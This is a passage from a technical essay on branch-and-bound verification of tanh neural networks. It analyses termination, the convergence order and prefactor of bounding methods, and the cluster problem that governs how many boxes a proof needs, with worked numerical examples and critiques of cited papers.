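The choice of neuron can keep the search from ending, because the score does not guarantee that every neuron is eventually cut. In practice the search tends to move to other neurons, since cutting a neuron whose lines already fit closely gains little. But the score measures the effect of only one cut. If a bound improves only after cuts on two different neurons, every single cut may appear worthless, and the search could then pick the same neuron each time. That neuron's range would shrink to a point while the other neurons'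 lines stayed loose.

A simple safeguard is to override the score at every k-th cut along a chain and halve the widest pre-activation range instead. For any fixed w > 0, every range then eventually shrinks to width w or less. While any range is wider than w, each forced cut halves such a range, and with finitely many neurons this can happen only finitely many times. All the lines therefore converge to their curves, even if GenBaB never recomputes the ranges of the neurons it doesn't cut.

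This is enough for a version of the theorem, if the bound is at least as strong as minimising over the convex relaxation with all the range constraints. As the ranges shrink, the values the relaxation allows come arbitrarily close to a true run of the network on some input, and the bound comes close to h at that input, which is at least m, so the box closes if the margin is positive. If no input is compatible with the ranges, the relaxation eventually has no solution, and the box closes as empty. For negative margins, the search should be best-first and test the input at which the relaxation reaches its minimum, since the middle of a box of pre-activation ranges may not correspond to any input. A verifier that stops improving the multipliers too early loses the guarantee, because they have to be close to their best values.

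For a network with few inputs, it's simpler to force a cut of the longest input edge at every k-th step and then recompute all the ranges with at least interval arithmetic. The original theorem then applies directly. On the running example, one such cut at x = 0.5 would immediately give the bound 0.164 on the right half if the verifier also rebuilt its convex functions.

A forced cut that doesn't help doubles the number of boxes below it, so k shouldn't be too small. The guarantee that the search ends also doesn't mean it ends quickly. A network with four layers of 100 neurons has 400 ranges, so with k = 10, forced cuts alone could take 4,000 levels to halve them all. No search gets that deep, and on networks of this size a good score matters more than forced cuts.

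### Is activation splitting incomplete?

Ugare and colleagues state that branch-and-bound with activation splitting, their term for cutting pre-activation ranges, "cannot yield complete verification" for tanh and sigmoid. They say input splitting is δ-complete for any activation function, citing the work on Charon by Anderson and colleagues. These claims suggest that someone who needs a guarantee on a tanh network should split inputs.

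The comparison holds the two methods to different standards. The paper's definition of a complete verifier allows no tolerance, and neither activation splitting nor input splitting meets it on tanh networks. With interval bounds, input splitting can't prove even g(x) ≥ 0, the kind of property the paper considers. If both methods are allowed a tolerance, activation splitting also ends on every problem, provided it uses forced cuts, well-chosen multipliers and a suitable test point.

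Ugare and colleagues don't prove their statement, which is a side point in a paper whose method and experiments concern ReLU networks. The statement is correct if it means that a finite number of cuts can make the analysis exact for a ReLU network but not for a tanh network.

Their claim about input splitting also needs the condition that the bounds are consistent, because the splitting rule alone doesn't make a search δ-complete. The bounds aren't consistent if the verifier keeps the pre-activation ranges from the root. They are right that input splitting scales badly. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, so halving every edge of its box once takes 3,072 cuts along each chain, compared with 400 for the pre-activations of the four-layer network.

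## How fast the bounds tighten

Consistent bounds and exhaustive splitting make the search end, but how soon depends on how quickly the error of the bounds falls as boxes shrink. Halving a box's width halves the error for some methods and quarters it for others. That rate determines how small a box must be before it closes, and so how many boxes a proof needs.

### Order and prefactor

Let w be the length of a box's longest edge, and let the error on a box B be the true minimum of h on B minus the lower bound L(B). Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013), in *The cluster problem revisited*, say that a bounding method has convergence order p if there is a constant K such that, for every box B in the domain,

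error on B ≤ K·w^p.

The constant K is the prefactor. A box closes once K·w^p is smaller than the lowest value of h on the box. If that value is 0.01 and K = 1, a method of order 1 needs w below 0.01, while a method of order 2 needs only w below 0.1. But a method of order 2 with K = 100 also needs w below 0.01, so the order alone doesn't determine which method is better.

Many papers measure the whole output range instead. Bompadre and Mitsos (2011), in *Convergence rate of McCormick relaxations*, compare the interval between a method's lower and upper bounds with the function's true range on the box. They limit either the interval's excess width or the larger of the errors at its two ends. Najman and Mitsos (2016), in *Convergence analysis of multivariate McCormick relaxations*, show that the two versions are equivalent, with values of K that differ by a factor of at most 2.

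A method that bounds the two ends of the range differently can have one order for the range and another for the minimum. For example, a tool that combines a second-order lower bound with an upper bound from interval arithmetic has order 1 by the range definition but order 2 for verifying h > 0, which uses only the lower bound.

The prefactor also depends on how the width of a box is measured. Bompadre and Mitsos use the diameter, which is √n times the edge length for an n-dimensional box with equal edges. Converting a second-order prefactor from diameters to edge lengths therefore multiplies it by n, which is 784 for a 28 × 28 digit image.

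### The error of a chord

A smooth activation looks almost straight on a short interval, which is why second-order bounds exist. Let σ be the activation, [l, u] a pre-activation range of width v, and C the chord that joins the ends of the curve. For any z strictly between l and u, choose λ so that the function

σ(t) − C(t) − λ(t − l)(t − u)

is 0 at t = z. It is also 0 at l and u, so it has three zeros, and its second derivative σ''(t) − 2λ must vanish at some point ξ in the range. Therefore

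σ(z) − C(z) = ½σ''(ξ)(z − l)(z − u).

The product (z − l)(u − z) is largest at the midpoint of the range, where it equals v²/4. The chord is therefore within max|σ''|·v²/8 of the curve.

For tanh, σ'' = −2t(1 − t²) with t = tanh(z). Its absolute value is largest at t = ±1/√3, where it equals 4/(3√3). The same calculation for other activations gives these constants.

| Activation | Largest absolute value of σ'' | Chord error on a range of width v |
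|---|---|---|
| tanh | 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.770 | at most 0.096v² |
| Sigmoid | 1/(6√3) ≈ 0.096 | at most 0.012v² |
| GELU | 2/√(2π) ≈ 0.798 | at most 0.100v² |
| Sine | 1 | at most 0.125v² |

The sigmoid's smaller constant gives it no advantage over tanh when the two networks compute the same function. Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, where σ is the sigmoid, the sigmoid network needs pre-activation ranges twice as wide and output weights twice as large. Its error is then 2 · 0.012 · (2v)² = 0.096v², the same as for tanh.

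The constants apply to the most curved part of each activation, which for tanh is near z = ±0.66. Around z = 3, tanh is almost flat, and the chord error is only about 0.0025v².

A tangent line that touches the curve at the midpoint of the range also has an error of at most max|σ''|·v²/8. If it touches at an end, the limit is four times larger. A line that keeps its slope from the root and only shifts up or down has an error that is only first order in v, as in the earlier example, where the error was about 0.09v.

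ReLU has no second derivative at 0. On the range [−v/2, v/2], its chord runs from 0 to v/2 and has the value v/4 at the kink, where ReLU is 0. The gap is v/4 for every v, so the order is 1. Only ranges with the kink inside them have this gap, so cutting at 0 removes the error.

### How order passes through layers

A network adds many activations together and feeds the results into further activations, which can reduce the order. Bompadre and Mitsos give a simple example, the sum of z and −z on the interval [−w/2, w/2]. The range of each term is exactly [−w/2, w/2]. Adding these ranges gives [−w, w], but the sum is always 0, so the error is w even though the bound on each term is exact.

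Interval arithmetic has order 1 on networks because it adds the ranges of neurons that share an input. The bound that uses one Lipschitz constant for the whole network also has order 1, because it subtracts a term proportional to the box's diameter.

To keep the higher order, a method has to pass functions of the input from layer to layer instead of ranges. McCormick relaxations do this by building a convex function below and a concave function above each intermediate result. Bompadre and Mitsos measure these relaxations by their pointwise order, which limits the gap between the function and its relaxation at every point of the box. The pointwise order of a sum is at least the lower of its two terms' orders, and that of a product is at least the smallest of 2 and its two factors' orders. When an activation is applied to an inner function, the order of the result is at least the lower of their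 two orders. Any pointwise order carries over to the bound on the minimum.

The rules for products and activations also need ranges for the intermediate results, but these ranges need only have order 1. In an example from Bompadre and Mitsos, f(z) = z − z² − 0.25 on [0.5 − ε, 0.5 + ε] has a true range of [−ε², 0], but interval arithmetic gives about [−2ε, 2ε]. If the next operation is squaring, the chord of the square on that range is about 4ε² near 0, so the upper relaxation has a second-order error. If the next operation is the absolute value, which has a kink like ReLU, the chord is about 2ε, so the error is first order.

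The same argument works for a smooth network whose verifier computes pre-activation ranges with plain interval arithmetic. By the layer-by-layer bound, the range of a neuron in layer k of a tanh network has a width of at most Λ₁Λ₂⋯Λₖ·w, where the Λ's bound the layers' Lipschitz constants. The error of a tangent or chord is at most half of max|σ''| times the square of this width, and the later layers magnify it by at most Λₖ₊₁⋯Λ_N. Adding up the contributions of layers 1 to N − 1 gives

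error ≤ 0.385·w² · Σₖ (Λ₁⋯Λₖ)²·(Λₖ₊₁⋯Λ_N).

The ranges have order 1, but the error depends on their squares, so the bound on the output has order 2.

The prefactor grows roughly with the square of the product of the Λ's, whereas for interval arithmetic it grows with the product itself. For the ten-layer network mentioned earlier, where each constant is 10, interval arithmetic has an error of at most 10¹⁰·w, and the second-order formula gives a limit of about 4 × 10¹⁸·w². The second-order guarantee is therefore better only for boxes narrower than about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Actual errors are usually much smaller than these worst-case limits, but the comparison shows why second-order convergence may be of little use in a deep network with loose ranges.

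Tighter pre-activation ranges reduce K without changing p. Shi and colleagues describe a separate bound propagation for each neuron, which brings the widths of these ranges closer to the true variation of the pre-activation on the box. That variation can be far below the product of the Λ's.

Another way to reduce K is to build the bounds from more flexible functions. In *Relaxation via Separable Estimators*, Zha, Villanueva and colleagues (2026) bound a function by sums of one-variable functions, which may be nonconvex but are still easy to minimise one variable at a time. They give conditions under which composition preserves second-order pointwise convergence. In their case studies, which include neural networks, these bounds could be consistently tighter than McCormick relaxations but took longer to compute.

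The last step, combining several output requirements into one h, can also reduce the order. If all requirements must hold, bounding each one separately and taking the smallest bound adds no error. If meeting any one of them is enough, h is the largest of several functions, and bounding them separately can add a large error. For the functions x and −x on [−w/2, w/2], each separate lower bound is −w/2, even though the larger of the two functions is never below 0. The error is w/2, so the order is 1. Minimising over the relaxations jointly avoids this, and the problem stays convex because the larger of two convex functions is convex.

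### The running example near its minimum

Repeatedly halving the domain [−1, 2] of the four-neuron network always leaves 0 one third or two thirds of the way along the box that contains it. The two cases give the same bounds because the network is symmetric, so the box [−w/3, 2w/3] of width w represents both. The minimum of g on this box is 0, so the error is the absolute value of the negative lower bound.

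At x = 0 the four pre-activations are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the slope of tanh at each of them is 0.420. As functions of x, the four terms of g therefore have slopes 0.420, −0.420, −0.840 and 0.840. Interval arithmetic takes the two rising terms at the left end of the box and the two falling terms at the right end, which gives the figure quoted earlier,

−(0.420 + 0.840 + 0.420 + 0.840) · w/2 = −1.26w

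for a box centred on 0. The result is the same wherever 0 lies in the box, because the slopes add up to zero and moving the box changes nothing to first order. The upper bound is about 1.26w, so the range definition gives a prefactor of 2.52, exactly twice as large.

Activation envelopes replace each term of g by the highest convex function below it. Near 0, the first two terms add up to 1.523 − 0.640x², and the other two add up to −1.523 + 2.559x². The second pair is convex, so its envelopes are the terms themselves. The first pair is concave, so its envelopes are chords, which together give

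1.523 − 0.640·(wx/3 + 2w²/9).

Adding the two parts gives 2.559x² − 0.213wx − 0.142w². Its minimum is −0.147w², at x = 0.042w.

The mean-value form is a third method, which bounds the slope of g instead of its curve. For a box with centre c, g(x) equals g(c) plus (x − c) times the slope at some point between them. If interval arithmetic shows that the slope lies in an interval D everywhere on the box, then

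L(B) = g(c) − (largest absolute value in D)·w/2

is a valid bound, and its error is at most the width of D times w/2. The width of D is itself proportional to w, so the order is 2. Near x = 0, the error is about 1.87w².

The table gives the errors without any approximation for small w, apart from rounding.

| Box width w | Interval arithmetic | Mean-value form | Activation envelopes |
|---|---|---|---|
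| 3 | 2.757 | 4.052 | 0.819 |
| 1.5 | 1.497 | 1.975 | 0.297 |
| 0.75 | 0.772 | 0.786 | 0.081 |
| 0.375 | 0.414 | 0.250 | 0.021 |
| 0.188 | 0.220 | 0.065 | 0.0051 |
| 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |

In the last rows, each halving of the box width divides the first error by a little less than 2 and the other two by about 4. The top rows don't follow this pattern. Each neuron's output lies between −1 and 1, so the interval bound on g can never fall below −4. On the whole domain, the mean-value form gives −4.052, which is looser than the −4 that holds for any input. Despite its higher order, it is still slightly worse than interval arithmetic at a width of 0.75 and becomes better only on smaller boxes.

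The two second-order methods differ by a factor of about 13 in K. At m = 0.1, a box closes when its error is below 0.1. Around x = 0, this takes two halvings of the domain with activation envelopes, four with the mean-value form, and six with interval arithmetic.

### αBB relaxations and orders above two

Christodoulos Floudas and coworkers developed the αBB relaxation, which treats the function as a whole instead of neuron by neuron. On a box with edges [lᵢ, uᵢ], it adds α(xᵢ − lᵢ)(xᵢ − uᵢ) to h for every input i. These terms are never positive on the box, so the result never exceeds h, and a large enough α makes it convex. Each term is at least −αw²/4, so the order is 2 with K at most αn/4 for n inputs, as Wechsung and colleagues show. With α = 1 and 784 inputs, K is at most 196.

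On the running example, the second derivative of g is never below about −3.46, so α = 1.73 is enough for the whole domain and K is at most 0.43. Recomputing α for each box can give much tighter bounds. On [−0.125, 0.25], for example, g is convex, so α can be 0 and the bound is exact. Bompadre and Mitsos likewise found that αBB became exact on a test function below a certain box size. The improvement depends on good bounds on the second derivatives, which are hard to get for a deep network.

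Bompadre and Mitsos prove that no convex relaxation can have a pointwise order above 2 on a smooth, nonlinear function. Suppose a curve's second derivative is at least M > 0 on an interval of width w. At the midpoint, any concave function above the curve must be at least the average of the curve's two end values, which exceeds the curve there by at least Mw²/8. This matches the chord error, so no other concave upper bound can have a higher order than the chord. The bound on the minimum can still converge faster at particular points, as the exact αBB bound shows.

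Reaching order 3 everywhere requires nonconvex functions. Taylor models approximate h by a polynomial of degree q plus a guaranteed error interval, and *Convergence analysis of Taylor models and McCormick-Taylor models* (Bompadre, Mitsos and Chachuat, 2013) proves that their order is at least q + 1. But the polynomial still has to be minimised, which is hard in general, and bounding it with a simpler method can lower the order.

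Kumar and Bajaj (2026), in *A Cubic Underestimator for Deterministic Global Optimization*, try to solve this with a quadratic Taylor expansion minus a cubic term, (Θ/6)·‖y − x‖³, where x is the expansion point. For large enough Θ, this function lies below h. They also claim that a suitable Θ makes it concave along every axis, so its minimum is at a corner of the box. But it can't be concave along an axis if h curves upwards along that axis at x, because the cubic term has no curvature there.

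For example, take h(y) = y²/2 on [−½, ½] with x = 0. Their condition allows Θ = 0.6, and the value at both corners is then 0.125 − 0.0125 = 0.1125. The true minimum is 0, so this lower bound is too high, and a verifier using it could close a box that contains a violation. In their tests on 130 benchmark problems, the method was faster than αBB and explored fewer boxes, but these results don't show that its bounds were valid. Even a corrected version would have to evaluate 2ⁿ corners for n inputs, which is over a million when n = 20.

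### Measuring p and K on a real network

Worst-case formulas usually give values of K that are far too large. For the running example, the layer formula gives 6.2, about 42 times the measured value of 0.147. It is therefore better to measure both numbers by extending the earlier consistency test, using the verifier that will do the proof.

1. Compute L(B) on the same kind of chain of shrinking boxes around a low point x₀, halving every edge each time.
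2. Estimate the true minimum on each box by running gradient descent inside it, and call the lowest value found U(B). The difference U(B) − L(B) is at least the true error.
3. Plot the logarithm of this difference against the logarithm of w. Since log(K·w^p) = log K + p·log w, the points should approach a straight line with slope p as w gets smaller.
4. Take K from the straight part, as the difference divided by w^p.
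5. Repeat this at several other inputs, and use the largest K.

Two neighbouring boxes are enough for a quick estimate. In the table, activation envelopes have errors of 0.0205 and 0.00515 (with more digits) at widths 0.375 and 0.1875. The ratio of the errors is 3.99, so the estimated order is log₂ 3.99 ≈ 2.00, and K = 0.00515/0.1875² ≈ 0.146.

The most common mistake is to fit the line to boxes that are too large. The two widest boxes in the table give a slope of only 1.46 for the envelopes. Extending that line to a width of 0.094 predicts an error of 0.0052, four times the actual error. The slope for interval arithmetic also settles slowly, from 0.90 between the widths 0.75 and 0.375 to 0.95 between the last two rows.

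It's also a mistake to replace U(B) with the value of h at the centre of the box. The centre value is good enough for checking consistency, but away from a minimum it exceeds the box's minimum by an amount proportional to w. On the running example, the slope of g at x = 0.5 is 1.25, so this adds about 0.63w to the apparent error, which would make a second-order method appear to have order 1.

At the other end of the plot, the error can fall below the computer's rounding error, and the points stop following the line. If they level off much earlier, for example at an error of 0.01, the verifier is probably reusing something it computed at the root or stopping the optimisation of its bounds too soon.

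The convergence order at a single input can also be atypical. Bompadre and Mitsos describe a relaxation of z⁴ that has order 4 at 0 but not at 1. In a smooth network, the error can be almost zero around an input where most neurons are in the flat parts of their activation curves, but large a short distance away. In a ReLU network, the error is zero on boxes where every neuron stays on one side of its kink, and first order where some neuron crosses it.

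A verifier that cuts pre-activation ranges never shrinks the input box, so the error can't usefully be plotted against the box's width. The user can instead narrow all the pre-activation ranges around their values at x₀ by the same factor and plot the error against that factor. The error should be the difference between L(B) and the lowest value of h among inputs that satisfy the range constraints. If the multipliers are poorly chosen, the plot levels off. The resulting K applies only when all the ranges narrow by the same factor, because a search that narrows only a few of them won't follow the same line.

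## How many boxes a proof needs

The smallest boxes in a proof are usually around the minimum of h, and there can be a great many of them, depending on p and K. Schichl, Markót and Neumaier write in *Exclusion regions for optimization problems* that repeated splitting creates many small boxes near each global minimum, and that processing them often dominates the total work. Du and Kearfott (1994) named this the cluster problem in *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization* and traced it to the convergence order.

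### Rings of boxes around a minimum

Suppose h has its minimum at a point x* inside the domain, and the search has already found the value h(x*). Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of h) at x*. Then λ is the curvature of h in its flattest direction, so moving a distance t away from x* raises h by at least about ½λt².

Du and Kearfott arrange the boxes near x* in rings. If every box has width w, a box in ring k lies k widths from x*, and h exceeds its minimum there by at least ½λk²w². The bound on the box is too low by at most K·w^p. The box therefore closes once ½λk²w² is larger than K·w^p, and only rings with

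k ≤ √(2K/λ) · w^(p/2 − 1)

can stay open. With p = 1 the limit on k grows like 1/√w, so with n inputs the number of open boxes grows like (1/w)^(n/2). With p = 2 the width cancels, and the number of open boxes stays the same however small they get.

They tested this on two functions, each with two inputs. The first, (x₁ + 1)² + (x₂ − 1)², has one minimum. The second, the six-hump camel back function, has fifteen critical points, two of which are global minima. The table gives the number of boxes left once the search had split them all to below a given width.

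| Function and bound | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.00625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minimum, order 1 | 119 | 236 | 467 | 927 | 1,057 |
| One minimum, order 2 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Six-hump camel back, order 1 | 105 | 149 | 291 | 571 | 1,140 |
| Six-hump camel back, order 2 | 35 | 23 | 29 | 29 | 27 |

With two inputs, halving the width should double the number of boxes at order 1 and leave it unchanged at order 2. Most of the figures fit this pattern, but the last step in the first row, from 927 to 1,057, is well short of doubling, and the paper doesn't explain why.

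### From the tolerance to a number of boxes

A user sets a tolerance on the value of h rather than a box width, so Wechsung and colleagues worked out in five steps how the number of boxes depends on the tolerance ε and on K.

1. Take the box that contains x*. In the worst case its lower bound is exactly K·w^p below the minimum. The search can stop only when this gap is at most ε, so the box must shrink to the critical width w* = (ε/K)^(1/p).
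2. Take a box of width w* on which h is everywhere more than ε above the minimum. Its bound is off by at most ε, so it is still above h(x*), and the box closes.
3. The remaining boxes touch the region where h is within ε of its minimum. In the worst case none of them closes before reaching width w*, so the search has to cover the whole region with boxes of that size.
4. For small ε, h is nearly quadratic in this region, which is therefore nearly an ellipsoid. It fits inside a ball of radius r = √(2ε/λ).
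5. The ball is 2r/w* boxes across, which works out as √(8/λ) · K^(1/p) · ε^(1/2 − 1/p).

Raising the last expression to the power n gives the rough number of boxes. As ε shrinks, this number grows like (1/ε)^(n/2) at order 1 and stays constant at order 2. At order 3 it falls like ε^(n/6), but this counts only the boxes in the shrinking region, not the whole search.

The four-neuron network at m = 0 shows the difference. Near x = 0, g is about 1.92x², so λ = 3.84. With ε = 0.000001, the region where g is at most ε is 0.0014 wide. Interval arithmetic has order 1 and K = 1.26 there, so it needs about 1,800 boxes to cover the region. Activation envelopes have order 2 and K = 0.147, so one box of the critical size is about twice as wide as the region.

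### Thresholds on the prefactor

Neumaier had earlier estimated the number of boxes by dividing the volume of the ellipsoid by the volume of a box. *Complete search in continuous global optimization and constraint satisfaction* (Neumaier, 2004) discusses the cluster problem. Wechsung and colleagues point out that the volume estimate becomes unreliable when n is large. Nearly all of a ball's volume then lies close to its surface, where a box may stick out of the ball and still be needed to cover it. The volume of a ball of fixed radius also goes to zero as n grows, so the estimate would wrongly suggest that clusters disappear in high dimensions.

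They instead count the covering boxes directly, placing one box of width w* centred at x*. At order 2, this box covers the whole ball if w* ≥ 2r, that is, if √(ε/K) ≥ 2√(2ε/λ), which simplifies to K ≤ λ/8.

If K is slightly larger, the ball bulges through the faces of the central box but doesn't pass its edges. One extra box on each of the 2n faces is enough, for a total of 1 + 2n. For larger K the ball also passes the edges, and 2n(n − 1) more boxes there bring the total to 1 + 2n². The table gives these upper bounds and their values for ten inputs.

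| Prefactor K at order 2 | Boxes needed at most | With n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| up to λ/8 | 1 | 1 |
| up to λ/4 | 1 + 2n | 21 |
| up to 3λ/8 | 1 + 2n² | 201 |
| up to λ/2 | 1 + 8n/3 − 2n² + 4n³/3 | 1,161 |
| just above 9λ/4 | exponential in n | about 6.3 million |

The fourth formula follows from their theorem, although their table has −3n² instead of −2n². Two methods of order 2 can thus differ by a factor of millions on the same problem.

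The thresholds are hard to meet with many inputs because K usually grows with n. For αBB relaxations, where K is at most αn/4, α must stay below 9λ/n to avoid the exponential case. With α = 1 and 784 inputs, λ would have to be above 87.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The global minimiser is unique and lies inside the domain, and the Hessian there is positive definite, so h curves upwards in every direction.
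- The search has already found the minimum value.
- The minimiser lies at the centre of its box. If it lies at a corner where boxes meet, 2ⁿ boxes contain it, and none of them can close early.
- The tolerance is small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold.

In the running example, repeated halving leaves the minimiser a third of the way in from one side of its box, not at the centre. Wechsung and colleagues account for this by replacing the width with twice the distance from the minimiser to the nearest side, which here is two thirds of the width. The condition for a single box then becomes K ≤ λ/18, where λ/18 is 0.21 in the example. Activation envelopes, with K = 0.147, still satisfy this condition.

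The results are also upper bounds. If the lower bound is exact near the minimum, as αBB can be, no cluster forms.

### The margin takes the place of the tolerance

A verifier compares its bounds with 0, so it doesn't need to find the minimum of h first. For a safe network, h is close to the margin m near its minimiser, so the critical width there is (m/K)^(1/p), with m in place of ε.

The theorem covers only the innermost region, but an integral can estimate the number of boxes in the whole proof. This estimate is an original calculation, not a result from the papers on clusters. Around an input x, a box closes at a width of about (h(x)/K)^(1/p), so its volume is about (h(x)/K)^(n/p). A small piece of the domain with volume dx therefore needs about dx divided by that volume, and adding up all the pieces gives

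N ≈ ∫ (K/h(x))^(n/p) dx.

The formula assumes that boxes are cubes, that K is the same everywhere, and that h doesn't vary much within a box.

We can find how N depends on m by dividing the region around the minimiser into shells, each twice as far out as the one before. At distance t from the minimiser, h is about m + ½λt², so m is the larger term within a distance of √(2m/λ), and beyond that h grows like t².

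At order 1, the boxes at distance t have a width proportional to t², so the number of boxes in a shell is proportional to (1/t)ⁿ. The innermost shells contain most of the boxes, and since they start at a distance proportional to √m, the total grows like m^(−n/2). At order 2, the width is proportional to t, so every shell needs about the same number of boxes, and the total grows with the number of shells, like log(1/m). Wechsung and colleagues found a constant number at order 2 because they counted only the boxes in the central region.

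*Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (Dym, 2020) describes the same growth for general optimisation. With order 1 the work is polynomial in 1/ε, and with order 2 it is a constant times log(1/ε). Dym adds that the constant can be very large on badly conditioned problems, where h is much flatter in some directions than in others. This is because, in the integral at order 2, halving the curvature in one direction multiplies N by √2, and the factors for different directions multiply.

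### The count on the running example

For interval arithmetic on the four-neuron network, p = 1, K = 1.26 and h is about m + 1.92x². Extending the integral over the whole line gives

N ≈ ∫ 1.26/(m + 1.92x²) dx = 1.26π/√(1.92m) ≈ 2.9/√m.

The estimate is about 29 boxes at m = 0.01 and 2,900 at m = 0.000001. The table compares these estimates with the number of boxes the search closes when it repeatedly halves [−1, 2].

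| Margin m | Estimate, order 1 | Interval arithmetic | Activation envelopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 15 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 29 | 44 | 5 |
| 0.000001 | 2,900 | about 4,000 | 12 |

The figure of 4,000 is the sum of the open boxes on each level, with g replaced by 1.92x². The other counts of closed boxes come from the bounds themselves. Halving takes more boxes than the estimate because it rarely produces the widest box that would close. A box slightly too wide to close has to be cut in two, and each half may be only half as wide as it could be. For small m the excess is between 0 and 100% and averages about 44%.

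With activation envelopes, each cut leaves open only the half that contains 0, and dividing m by four adds one cut. The integral for order 2 gives 0.28·ln(1/m) + 0.76, or about 4.6 boxes at m = 0.000001, well below the actual 12. It correctly grows as ln(1/m), but its coefficient is too small because K is so small that h varies a lot within each box.

An exact tie with tolerance ε behaves the same way, with ε in place of m. Settling the tie to within 0.000001 therefore also takes about 4,000 boxes with interval arithmetic and 12 with envelopes.

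### More inputs

With one input, even 4,000 boxes are no trouble for a computer. To see what happens with more, add up n copies of the network, each with its own input:

h(x₁, …, xₙ) = g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ) + m.

This is a tanh network with 4n hidden neurons. The smallest curvature at the minimum is still 3.84, but the errors of the copies add up, so the prefactors become 1.26n for interval arithmetic and 0.147n for envelopes. The table lists the integral estimate for interval arithmetic and, for envelopes, the fewest boxes with which repeated halving could finish.

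| Inputs n | Order 1, m = 0.01 | Order 1, m = 0.000001 | Order 2, m = 0.000001 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 2,900 | 12 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 10 million | 23 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 50 billion | 34 |
| 5 | 190 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 59 |

The last column counts only the cuts needed to shrink the box around the minimiser. Each cut adds at least one box, so this count is a minimum, and the number of boxes is higher when neighbouring boxes also stay open. By the thresholds, this happens from n = 4, where 0.147n exceeds λ/8, even if the minimiser is always at the centre of its box. At n = 59, the prefactor passes 9λ/4 and the guarantee becomes exponential in n.

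With five inputs and a margin of 0.01, interval arithmetic is already close to impractical, but a second-order method is not. Shrinking the margin by a factor of 10,000 multiplies the estimated number of boxes for interval arithmetic, a first-order method, by 10¹⁰.

### Minima on the boundary

So far the minimiser has been inside the domain, where the slope of h is zero. In a robustness query, which asks whether small changes to an input can alter its classification, the minimiser often lies on the boundary of the perturbation box. The slope of h is usually nonzero there, so moving from the boundary into the box raises h in proportion to the distance, not its square.

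Kannan and Barton (2017), in *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization*, consider a minimiser from which h rises at a rate of at least s > 0 in every permitted direction, with distance measured as the sum of the absolute changes in the inputs. The width of the region where h is within ε of its minimum is then proportional to ε, as is the critical box width ε/K of a first-order method. Their ratio doesn't depend on ε, so first-order bounds can be enough to keep the number of boxes from growing as ε shrinks. By their theorem, one box covers the region if K ≤ s/4, and 1 + 2n boxes cover it if K ≤ s/2.

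In the running example, restrict x to [0.25, 0.75], where g rises from 0.116, and lower the output by a constant so that the margin is m again. At the minimiser x = 0.25 the slope is 0.895, and interval arithmetic has K = 0.958. The integral becomes

N ≈ ∫ 0.958/(m + 0.895y) dy,

where y is the distance from 0.25. It grows like 1.07·ln(1/m), and its value at m = 0.000001 is 14. Actual halving takes about 30 boxes, compared with 4,000 for the minimum at x = 0.

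At the minimiser, some of the n inputs may be at an end of their range and others strictly inside it. If q inputs are strictly inside, h is flat to first order only in those q directions. The region where h is close to m then extends about √m in each of those directions and about m in each of the others, so a first-order search needs on the order of m^(−q/2) boxes, or log(1/m) if q = 0. For a network with many inputs, the number of boxes can therefore depend far more on q than on n.

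The dimension n still matters when the minimiser is at a corner, because the constant in front of log(1/m) grows with n. With five copies of the restricted example, the first-order estimate is about 2,000 boxes at m = 0.000001, which is far fewer than 10¹⁸ but over a hundred times the estimate for one input.

The number of boxes also depends on the shape of the permitted region. If a robustness query limits the straight-line distance from the original image instead of the change in each pixel, the region is a ball. From a minimiser on the ball's surface, h rises linearly towards the inside but only quadratically in the n − 1 directions along the surface. First-order bounds therefore produce a cluster of boxes almost as large as for a minimum in the interior.

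### Boxes just outside the permitted region

A ball causes a second problem, because some of the search's boxes lie partly or wholly outside it. The property may fail just outside the ball. Such a failure doesn't count, but the search can't close a box that contains one by showing that h is positive on the whole box. It has to prove that the box contains no permitted input, and its bound on the constraint may be too loose to do so until the boxes are very small.

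Kannan and Barton illustrate this with the problem of minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0 and −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, where the only feasible point is 0. Their lower bound for x² is its true minimum on the box minus the width of the box, so its order is 1. A point at distance t to the left of 0 violates the constraint by only t², so the search can use the constraint to discard a box there only if the box is narrower than about t². The objective value at that point is −t, which is below the true minimum of 0, so a search with tolerance ε can use the objective to discard the box only if t is at most ε.

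The integral method gives the number of these boxes. A box at distance t needs a width of t², so integrating dt/t² from ε to 1 gives about 1/ε boxes. With ε = 0.001, the search needs about 1,000 boxes to rule out infeasible points. A second-order bound for x² can rule out boxes of width proportional to t, which reduces the number to roughly log(1/ε).

First-order bounds can be enough here too. Kannan and Barton require that either the objective or the constraint violation grows linearly along every direction leading out of the permitted region, and that the prefactors are small enough. Their example breaks this condition because x² is flat at 0. A ball also breaks it when there are at least two inputs, because a step along its surface changes both quantities only to second order. An ordinary perturbation box avoids the issue because the search starts with that box and never leaves it.

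### What n means when the search cuts pre-activations

When a search cuts pre-activation ranges, the pre-activations still can't vary independently, because the inputs determine all of them. Setting n to the number of neurons would ignore this dependence. For a network with four layers of 100 neurons, it would give n = 400, and a cluster could then be enormous.

Kannan and Barton consider problems with n variables and e equations, where the equations determine e of the variables as smooth functions of the others. They show that the nearly optimal points then lie on a surface with n − e dimensions, so the exponent in the number of boxes is n − e instead of n. The number also gains a factor for each variable that changes faster than the ones that determine it. Their paper doesn't discuss neural networks, but the result carries over if we treat each pre-activation as a variable defined by an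 equation. Each pre-activation then adds one variable and one equation, so the exponent is the number of inputs.

In the running example, the four pre-activations trace a straight line through a four-dimensional box as x varies. If the search cuts every range into pieces of width w, moving x by one unit crosses 1/w cuts for each of the first two neurons and 2/w for each of the other two, or 6/w in total. An interval of x of length ℓ passes through at most about 6ℓ/w + 1 combinations of pieces, whereas a grid over four independent ranges would contain a number of combinations proportional to (1/w)⁴.

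The search still has to close the combinations that the line misses. In a network with one hidden layer, the pre-activations are linear in the inputs, so a linear program detects empty combinations exactly. In deeper networks, a pre-activation depends on earlier ones through curved activations, which the verifier relaxes. A combination that no input reaches can then stay open if it is close to a reachable one, like the boxes just outside a ball.

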